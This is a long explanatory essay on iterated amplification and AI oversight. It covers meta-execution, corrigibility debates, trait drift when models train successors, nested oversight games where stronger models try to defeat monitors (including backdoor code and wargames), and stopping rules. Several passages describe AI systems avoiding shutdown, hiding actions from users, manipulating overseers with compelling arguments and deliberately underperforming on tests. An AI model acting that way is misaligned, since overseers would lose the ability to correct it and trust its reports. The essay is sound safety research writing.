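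In Christiano's simplest test case, a helper fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the magic phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, separate helpers hold the separate words, and others combine their meanings into something like "a person is not doing a certain activity", so no one has to look at the phrase. An attacker then has to get the helpers to produce the phrase themselves, rather than just write it in a letter. The helpers can make that difficult by varying their wording at random. This would not help if the dangerous phrase were a common one, such as "one more".

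The method needs repeated rounds because splitting every message into single words would be very slow. A long message can first go to helpers that handle whole sentences. A separate step then makes those helpers safer by sending sentences to helpers that handle single words.

Some judgements can't be broken into smaller ones. A person may react to a thought experiment within seconds without being able to say why, and the reaction may be badly wrong. Christiano suggests asking about many random variants of the case and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. If a description of a crowded station makes H feel that crowding matters more than anything else, the system can change the city, the hour and the people in the story to see whether the feeling persists. This can show that a reaction depends on the details, but it can't detect an intuition that is wrong in every version.

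### The argument that survives every review

A harder case is what Christiano calls an unreasonably compelling argument. Human arguments mostly make H's beliefs more accurate, but a system much more capable than H might find arguments that could convince H of almost anything. Changing how the helpers handle words does not protect against these arguments, because the helpers eventually have to evaluate them.

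Christiano's test is whether H would still endorse being persuaded after seeing how it happened. Suppose H accepts an argument for the tunnel and then reviews a plain list of its steps, such as "this conclusion followed from those two premises." If the argument was a trick, either a single step seemed valid only because of how it was worded, or the list misled H about whether the steps add up. In the first case, the helpers can split that step further.

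The second possibility could repeat at every level, with H convinced by the argument, then by the account of its evaluation, then by the account of that review, and so on. Such an argument would be a fixed point, because another review would not change H's verdict. It would also limit security amplification, because however many rounds the developer ran, attacking the system would never be harder than finding that argument.

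Christiano was unsure what to make of this. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong, and he thought that an argument which survived every review might deserve to be accepted. That is reasonable if each review applies a new standard, but less reassuring if they all share a blind spot. Suppose H gives no weight to people who will move to the city in twenty years. An argument that ignores them will pass every review. Its survival shows that H endorses it, and H's endorsement may be all that amplification can guarantee, but the future residents would still have grounds to complain.

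### Why meta-execution is not enough

Christiano later wrote in a note added to his proposal that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution cannot work on its own.

One difficulty, raised by Eric Langlois in a point about meta-execution, is that a group of helpers who pass messages and follow instructions can act as a general-purpose computer. One message can store the data, another can keep track of the current position, and the helpers can carry out the steps. In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his whole approach was doomed, and *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) records that $3,000 went to Langlois for this argument. Many systems have this ability by accident. Attackers already exploit it in ordinary software by stringing together fragments of a program's own code to make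 it do something its designers never intended.

An input could therefore leave every helper unharmed and still lead the group to run a program the attacker chose. Giving each helper only a small piece of the task could make that helper more secure, but William Saunders added that it may make this group-level problem worse, since a helper who sees very little is less able to notice what the group is doing.

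The alternative is to let H see more. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders distinguishes between high-bandwidth overseers, who take in a lot of information at once, and low-bandwidth overseers, who take in little. He reads Christiano as expecting that a high-bandwidth overseer would be so vulnerable to attack that it would become misaligned after some number of rounds. A low-bandwidth overseer avoids some of that danger, but using one first requires a way to split tasks into tiny pieces without losing either skill or the intention to help.

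### The corrigibility argument

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) argues that the process can tolerate small faults, such as slight changes to H's values, if the system helps people to repair them. A corrigible system helps the people in charge to notice and correct its mistakes. Christiano uses the word broadly to include keeping people informed, leaving them in control and helping them to work out what they want.

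Suppose X has a slightly distorted idea of H's values. If X pursued that idea, it would tend to build a successor with the same distortion. But a corrigible X can tell that H would prefer a more accurate idea, even if X doesn't know what that is, so it reports its doubts and helps H improve the next assistant. Many starting points then lead towards the same acceptable result. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, and compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

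A small calculation makes the idea more precise. Let each round add one unit of drift, and let the system and H together repair a fraction c of the gap that has built up. The gap changes like this:

new gap = (1 − c) × old gap + 1.

Suppose each round repairs a fraction c of the existing gap between the process and human values, then adds one unit of new drift. The gap settles at 1/c units. With 20% repair it never exceeds 5 units, whereas with no repair it reaches 25 after 25 rounds. An exception to Christiano's argument is that drift can become large enough to damage corrigibility itself. Suppose repair stops once the gap passes 6 units. With 20% repair, the gap never gets that large. With 10% repair, it would settle at 10, so it passes 6 in the ninth round and then grows without limit. The two processes would look much alike for the first few rounds.

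Why the system accepts correction also matters. Some systems might accept it only because they share H's long-term goals and correction helps achieve them. Christiano considers this fragile, because a slight difference in goals would turn such a system against the people overseeing it. He prefers a system that acts on what H wants now, including H's wish to be able to switch it off. Predicting such wishes doesn't take a detailed model of human values. For example, a system can learn that most people dislike being lied to long before it learns how much they value parks.

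*"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason to doubt that correction comes so easily. Whatever goal an AI has, being shut down makes that goal harder to reach, so a capable AI will tend to avoid shutdown. Christiano answers that a system which acts on H's current preferences is an exception, since H has preferences about shutdown too. The disagreement is then about whether training produces that kind of system.

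Stuart Armstrong raises a different objection in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). He argues that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires the AI to work out human values after all, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and longer-term. It is fairly clear what it means to leave H in control of an off switch, but much less clear for a forty-year transport plan when X chooses which options H hears about.

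*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels, without sacrificing performance. This could help a developer specify what X should aim at, but it doesn't settle whether X will learn that goal, or whether the next X will learn it again.

Christiano called his argument informal, gave about even odds that corrigibility is a clean and useful concept, and warned that a system that learned to be corrigible could still fail on inputs unlike its training data. When a commenter on *Prize for probable problems* objected that alignment depends most on extreme situations, which are hard to test, Christiano agreed that learned habits would stop working in such situations. He hoped that corrigibility would survive, but was less confident that the available techniques could prevent a catastrophic failure.

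### Can good parts make a bad whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, published a critique of amplification in 2018 that includes Christiano's replies. His main objection is that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. For example, thousands of good people could each operate one small part of an enormous calculating machine by following rules. If none of them knows what the machine is calculating, their goodness can't affect whether the result helps or harms anyone.

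Yudkowsky gave a test case in which each copy of a helper works for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asked whether a long series of these copies could invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks. If they could do it only by following steps that none of them understood, he saw no way for their values to guide the outcome.

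In a later discussion, Christiano accepted that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. His narrower claim is that systems become harmful because of particular pressures, such as a search for whatever scores highest. The plan is to start with weak helpers that don't run such searches, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce one, and repeat. He agreed that if the helpers ended up running a harmful search unintentionally, the method would have achieved nothing.

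Unfortunately, people can build such a search out of innocent questions. Langlois pointed out that H might ask one copy of X what an action would lead to, ask another how good that outcome would be, and repeat this for many actions. Suppose H badly overrates one plan in a thousand. About ten of 10,000 candidates will then be badly overrated, and the plan that looks best is quite likely to be one of those ten. This can happen even if every copy of X answers honestly, because the harm comes from picking the top-rated plan from a long list.

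Christiano suggests that helpers ask what to do given that they have only a best guess about H's values, which leaves room to check with H. Asking "What behaviour is best according to these values?" would treat that guess as final. In his everyday example, a helper looking for the fastest way to make toast should consider the drawbacks of each method while devising it, so that it never optimises for speed alone. This seems sensible, but someone has to keep to it through thousands of subquestions, and Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what H should do to stay corrigible.

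He and Yudkowsky thought much of their disagreement was about whether people can split difficult thinking into parts that they still understand. Ought's experiments on factored cognition had mixed results on puzzles and film reviews, and they are too small to settle the question.

### How exact does the imitation have to be?

Yudkowsky very much liked the scheme's use of imitation, because a perfect imitation of a decent person would be as decent as the person. Ordinary training offers nothing similar, because a test can confirm that a system does what the developer wanted without confirming that it does nothing else. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly sends mobile phone signals from the computer's memory. Checking that the cube is solved is easy but doesn't reveal the signals.

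Perfect imitation is unrealistic, however, so it matters how quickly the protection fades as the imitation gets worse. Yudkowsky argued that this depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy that differs from the person only in being slightly less clever would probably be safe, but one that merely passes for the person in conversation could differ in any way that people can't detect. He also thought close imitation would require an AI so powerful that developers would first need a safe way to build it.

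Christiano agreed that nobody should count on perfect imitation. He expected imperfect copies to make plenty of mistakes, but hoped that being less competent would not also make them harmful. He relied on two further techniques to rule out hidden side effects. The first, informed oversight, gives a smarter overseer some insight into how the weaker system reached its answer. The second, training against the worst case, includes using proofs or inspection to find inputs on which the system might fail badly. He said that if someone convinced him either technique was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

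Language models imitate people far better than they did in 2018, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that close imitation requires a dangerously powerful system. This progress does less to answer his worry about safety, because the sort of imitation he trusted least was producing text that readers can't tell from a person's.

### Values that don't fit into small pieces

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, won half the prize money for a different objection. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018) begins with the example of translation. A skilled translator draws on knowledge they can't put into words, which comes to mind only when they read a whole sentence in context. If they receive one word at a time, most of that knowledge goes unused.

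Dai argues that to carry out a request well, a person forms a picture of whoever made it, guesses what they meant, and weighs the literal request against their values. A helper that sees only a fragment of the task can't do much of this, so it will take words too literally and miss ambiguities. Asked to make some money, it might hack a bank without knowing that the user would be appalled.

H must therefore choose between large pieces, which expose H to manipulation, and small pieces, which prevent H from applying values that H can't spell out. Having the system learn from other people doesn't avoid the problem, because they face the same choice.

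Christiano replied in the discussion that hacking the bank would be a failure of competence. It would be incorrigible only if, for example, the system hid the hack because it knew the user would object, or reduced the usual ways users could give feedback. He hoped to find a basic set of helpers that never does such things and that gets better at understanding people as amplification proceeds. The early versions could be clumsy as long as they stayed correctable.

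The distinction is useful and makes the goal easier to reach, but it also makes the goal less ambitious. Dai had understood corrigibility to include modelling the user about as well as another person could, and Christiano acknowledged that his writing had been unclear. He called the objection reasonable but not decisive. He also accepted that the process might slow moral progress relative to other kinds of progress, and that even good helpers would not settle whether values drift during long deliberation.

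### What happens when models train their successors

Experiments can directly test one route to drift, in which models pass on traits through training. Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and contempt for humanity. Each model then wrote the training data for the next. The researchers counted a trait as having grown if, in any cycle from the fourth on, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 above that of the first model with the trait.

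The traits mostly held steady or faded. When models wrote free-form documents and their successors trained on them, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When the models learned from answers to questions, growth was rare and depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started the chain with 24 examples but almost vanished when they started it with 26. They also repeated a run in which it had grown, changing only the random choices, and it grew in none of the ten repeats. In the same test for flattery, the trait grew in five of ten repeats.

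Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, gave a different result. The answer marked as better always came from the latest model, and the other came from the original. When each cycle continued from the latest model's weights, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting each cycle from the original model mostly prevented this. In the one exception, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

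Growth often damaged the writing. One chain of optimistic models ended up producing little except lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. The damage from continued preference training was harder to spot, because the judge model still rated the answers as fairly coherent even as the sentences became very short.

These chains included no aided person, so 12 in 270 is not an estimate of how often amplification drifts. H could push against or in favour of a trait that the models in these experiments just passed on. The preference experiment assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers, and an H who consistently preferred confident, agreeable answers would have a similar but weaker effect. The datasets were also small, and each trait was scored on only 12 questions.

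A model can pass a trait to another model through training data that shows no sign of the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed a stronger preference for owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. Reading the training data is therefore an incomplete safeguard, and a developer who restarts every round from the same base model leaves it possible for traits to pass between rounds in this way.

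### When a model takes up its values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' values through a single course of training. They asked each saved version of a model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic, then measured how far the balance of these stances shifted and how early in training it did so.

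Training on example answers had a large, early effect on the views models expressed. One small Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. The same model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and nobody had chosen them for their views on immigration.

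Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two standard datasets changed the models' stances much less. They call the changes "minimal", but some were larger than that word suggests. On climate change, for example, one method raised support by 27 points and another by 20. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and seldom in the values they expressed. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, DPO moved the models' stances a long way. Another method, PPO, barely moved them, probably because it penalises a model for straying from its starting point.

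This is compatible with the findings of Roe and colleagues, who saw traits grow under preference training and mostly hold steady or fade under imitation. Their preference pairs differed in the same direction in every cycle, while most pairs in the standard datasets did not. Imitation can give a model new values quickly and then have little further effect, while preference training can keep changing the model for as long as the pairs differ in a consistent direction. In amplification, the values in the first set of example answers therefore deserve careful review, as does any consistent bias in H's later choices.

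### Signs of drift

The most useful check has to start before the first round. Before working with the assistant, the original people record their judgements, with reasons, on a fixed set of questions. Every later X and every later aided person answers the same questions. Many of the questions should supply all the facts, as in the example of the two scored designs, so that a different answer must come from weighing those facts differently. The set must stay out of the training data.

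Each round's answers should be compared with the original answers as well as with the previous round's. Suppose X agrees with the original people on 95% of 550 questions and then loses one point a round. The margin of error is about two points, so each round's drop could be chance. After ten rounds, agreement is down to 85%, which is well outside that margin. The margin is wider for individual topics, at about six points for 50 questions and 95% agreement.

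A fall in agreement can mean that the standard has got worse or better. To find out which, the tester can show the original people the old and new answers in random order, with the best case for each, and ask which they endorse. People who have never used the assistant should judge the answers too. If these newcomers side with the old answers and H sides with the new ones, H may have moved along with X. This test can't rule out an argument that misleads everybody, and it works only for questions people can still understand.

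Other checks cover particular routes:

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question in many wordings, with incidental details changed | A judgement that depends on presentation | An intuition that is wrong in every version |
| Have X state the weights behind a recommendation, then change one and see whether the answer changes | A value judgement hidden inside a figure | Weights that X states but doesn't use |
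| Score every round for traits that raters tend to reward, such as flattery, excessive hedging and forced cheerfulness | Steady growth in a known trait | Any trait that nobody thought to list |
| Compare the values in preferred and rejected answers before training on them | A consistent push in one direction | Traits that pass through data with no visible sign of them |
| Give someone who knows the subject the whole plan as well as its parts | Unfairness that no single part reveals | Manipulation that works on people who see the whole |
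| Tell X that one of its standards is wrong, and see whether it helps to find the other answers affected | Resistance to correction, or a repair that stops at one answer | A system that cooperates only when it recognises a test |

Roe and colleagues recommend tracking the traits that human raters are likely to reward, because continued preference training would strengthen them. These traits include refusing and answering cautiously. A model that deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities could look merely modest, and raters who like modesty would reward it.

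## Deciding how many rounds to run

A developer can bring an assistant to a given level of ability in a few large rounds or many small ones. Using more rounds keeps each new assistant's ability closer to that of the team judging it, which makes its mistakes easier to catch, but also gives errors and drift more chances to build up. Nobody has measured the best number of rounds for amplification. The closest thing to a worked answer comes from nested oversight, in which each model in a chain oversees a stronger one.

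### A model of the trade-off

Engels and colleagues set out the model in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat the oversight. Each model gets two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for overseeing and one for defeating oversight. The overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

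Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one.

Both skills depend on general ability. Models too weak to play the game all have similarly low skill. Above some threshold, skill rises linearly with general ability until extra ability no longer helps. The slope of this line is how many points of skill a model gains for each point of general ability.

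Suppose both slopes are 1, and the developer wants to oversee a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Suppose also that the domain gap is 0, meaning that the first overseer is exactly as good at overseeing as the final model is at defeating oversight. An opponent with the same general ability as its overseer would then be 400 points behind in the game. Each jump in ability uses up part of that lead:

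| Steps | Size of each jump | Overseer's remaining lead | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

The last column is the product of the steps' chances of success, because every step must succeed. Two steps give the highest overall chance. Smaller jumps keep making each step safer, but no step's chance of success can exceed 90.9%, the overseer's chance against an opponent of equal ability. Beyond two steps, the extra safety no longer makes up for the extra chances to fail.

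A wider gap calls for more steps. If the final model is 800 points ahead and the overseer would lead by 400 at equal ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25%, and four steps 33%, the highest rate for any number of steps. With both slopes at 1, the best number of steps levels off at about one for every 174 points of the gap in general ability, even in games that are very easy for the overseer.

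One step is best when the overseer has no lead at equal ability. With no lead and a 400-point gap, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. One step is also best when the first overseer's skill has already levelled off, since a more capable overseer would do no better. If skill at overseeing improves faster with general ability than skill at defeating oversight does, each new overseer is in a stronger position than the last, which favours more steps.

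### What the estimates show

Engels and colleagues measured these skills in four games. In Mafia, five players try to identify a hidden opponent. In debate, a judge chooses between two opposing cases. In backdoor code, a reviewer looks for hidden behaviour in a program. In the wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI system under control in a role-played scenario. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game.

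| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A debate judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's large lead over them is less impressive than it looks. Judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, which is a more encouraging result for debate.

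The low figures are a reason for caution about large gaps, but they are not forecasts. The researchers ran single games between pairs of models, fitted lines to the results, and used those to calculate what a chain of overseers would do, without running one. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Their models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is wider than the range they tested. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they tried to defeat oversight because a prompt told them to. A model that had acquired that aim in training might behave differently.

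The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time. The chain would succeed 76% of the time if the two failures always happened together, and 52% of the time if they never did. Overlap can also change the best number of steps. If failures always coincided, a four-step chain would succeed 84.9% of the time, more often than a two-step one. So "two is best" is only a rough guide for a developer who doesn't know how much failures overlap.

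Unlike a round of nested oversight, each round of amplification also has to produce the next assistant. An extra round takes time and money, and it may not make the assistant any better.

### How much another round adds

Several studies from 2026 repeated a distillation step and measured the gain each time. None included a person aided by AI, so they can only suggest what a developer should expect.

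In *Ask to Distill* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a small student model to write code by learning from a larger teacher model. The first round raised the student's average score from 29.0% to 40.5%. The second and third rounds together added only 0.44 points, even though the researchers generated new training questions for each round and reported the best result from each. The teacher scored 55.6%, so the student still had more to learn. Sun and colleagues suggest that the student may have learned most of what it easily could from this teacher in the first round.

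*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model not to keep repeating an approach that has failed. Over four rounds on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 58.6%, 61.2% and 62.1%, then fell to 61.0%. The drop amounts to eight or nine problems out of 770, which could easily be chance. The researchers saw no collapse, but they recommend one or two rounds because each further round takes about as many resources as the last and adds little. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) reports steady gains over three batches of training and none from a fourth teacher in preliminary tests.

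Other processes kept improving for longer. *LoOPSD* (2026) describes a method that builds a new teacher from the current model in every round. On school mathematics problems, with the model's reasoning tightly limited, accuracy rose from 33.8% after the first round to 50.9% after the sixth. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model trained on its own programs after a strict automatic check removed the faulty ones. The share of its programs that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2% over three rounds, and only about 5 points of that gain came from the first round.

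The studies by Sun and Cao each kept one teacher throughout, so the student was catching up with a fixed target. In the two studies where the student kept improving, either the teacher improved too or a reliable check removed bad examples. Amplification is supposed to work like the improving teacher, because H gets a better assistant each round. If H's judgements stop improving, amplification becomes more like learning from a fixed teacher, and the gains will probably shrink in the same way.

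The timing of the teacher's updates matters too. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) compares three schedules for a model learning spatial reasoning. Updating the teacher after every training step eventually made performance collapse, and never updating it stopped the gains after the first round. The gains continued only when the teacher was updated between rounds. This gives some support to keeping rounds separate, although continuous updates worked in the 2018 toy experiments, which averaged over recent versions of X.

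### Does a chain beat a single jump?

Large jumps in size from teacher to student seem to waste some of the student's ability. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the weak teacher and strong student are closer in size. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter student peaked at 77.7% on mathematics problems with their smallest teacher and at 87.3% with a teacher of its own size.

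Going through models of intermediate size didn't help when Bao and colleagues tried it. Every chain did worse than going directly from the smallest teacher to the final student, even though the intermediate teachers scored higher than the smallest one. At equal scores, smaller teachers passed on more of their skill.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got the opposite result after adding a filter. They trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether each of its answers was correct, and kept only the answers rated most likely to be correct for training. One teacher got 52.6% of general knowledge questions right, but 98% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. With this filter, a chain of students, each teaching the next, outperformed direct transfer as the students got larger.

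The two teams used different training methods and tasks, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. Still, extra steps would plausibly help more when something removes errors between them. The filter needs correct answers to learn from, although these can come from a related set of questions. It worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A filter trained on construction costs might therefore be of little use for judging whether a transit plan is fair.

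### Weighing one more round

The size of the expected gain limits how much risk is worth taking. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the first round gained 11.5 points and the second 0.29. If a failure in the second round would go unnoticed and wipe out everything gained so far, that round would be worth running only if the chance of such a failure was below about 2.5%. For the third round, which gained 0.15 points, the limit would be about 1.3%. A failure that also did harm outside the laboratory would lower these limits further.

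If the developer notices that a round has failed, only that round's work is lost, because the previous assistant is still available. Better tests can therefore justify running more rounds even if they don't make failures rarer.

The developer also has to consider how often the whole process will run. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a half-life for control. If a complete chain has a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, and a company runs one chain a month, its chance of having avoided such a failure falls to 50% after 69 months.

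### When to stop

It is better to write the stopping rules before the first round than when a promising new assistant is waiting for approval. Any of the following three conditions should halt the process, at least until somebody finds and fixes the cause.

**The aided person no longer beats the assistant.** Once H's judgements with help are no better than X's own answers, training on them adds nothing on average. A narrow lead in one test isn't enough to justify another round. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the aided person gets 70 right that X gets wrong, and X gets 50 right that the aided person gets wrong. The aided person leads by 2 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the lead may not be real. The developer can collect more questions or try a different form of help before deciding whether to continue.

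Once the questions are too hard for any expert to mark, a developer who runs more rounds is assuming that the pattern from easier questions will hold, which is a good reason to take smaller steps.

If the failure rate on equally difficult questions rises over a complete round, despite the votes and spot checks, that is a sign that correction no longer keeps up with error. Errors that all copies of X share need to be counted separately, because they can increase while the total number of errors is still falling.

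A measure of how a model works may level off before the model's accuracy does. Cao and colleagues scored their model's repetition from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.678 to 0.568 and then 0.346 over the first two rounds and hardly changed after that, while accuracy rose slightly for one more round. This is only one model on one task, but such a measure is easy to record.

**People no longer understand what they approve.** An assistant can pass every test of accuracy while the people in charge lose track of what they are building. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose checking for this directly by having independent auditors choose a piece of work and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it. Those people may use AI tools to find and display material but must answer the questions themselves. They need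 to thoroughly understand the design, what the software does and why they made their main decisions, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field understands.

The auditors try to establish what people understood when they approved the work, so studying for the meeting shouldn't help. A single critical gap is enough to fail. The organisation must then pause releases of anything that depends on that work, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, it must also withdraw earlier releases. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

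In the transit example, an auditor might ask H why the second design won, which assumption mattered most, and what would reverse the choice. If H can only repeat X's summary, H has not really judged the plan.

This rule limits how far amplification can go, because the method is meant to reach answers that no one person could work out or fully check. The proposal eases this conflict by testing what the team understands as a whole, so one person can explain the tunnel and another the finances. But Ought's experiments showed how people can check every part and still miss what connects them, so at least one person should be able to explain how the parts support the conclusion. If nobody can, the developer should stop, even if further rounds might make the system more capable.

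No laboratory has tried these audits yet, and the grading standards are untested, but there are signs that people are paying less attention. In a study of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, Bodkin and colleagues found that the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. This drop is a reason to test people's understanding, though it doesn't prove they have lost it, since fewer comments might partly mean better code.

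Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of automation research to argue that people overseeing a capable system lose skill and attention when it rarely needs them to step in. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve work that is fluent and easy to skim, developers train on those approvals, and the next system produces more work of that kind. Nobody has yet measured this loop over repeated rounds. Amplification would be especially exposed, because it trains on H's judgements.

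Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs. Reviewers may spend less time on each item while approving just as many, stop spending extra time on complicated items, overrule the system less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. Any of these could also mean the assistant has improved and needs less checking. Planting known errors in its work helps distinguish the two explanations. If H caught 32 of 40 planted errors in the first round and catches 20 of 40 equally difficult ones in the fifth, H's checking has almost certainly got worse.

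Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may learn to look careful if their jobs depend on the numbers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, and having reviewers regularly do the work without AI. In an amplification process, the developer should also set aside every judgement H has made since last passing the test, and have someone else check a sample before any of them go into the training data.
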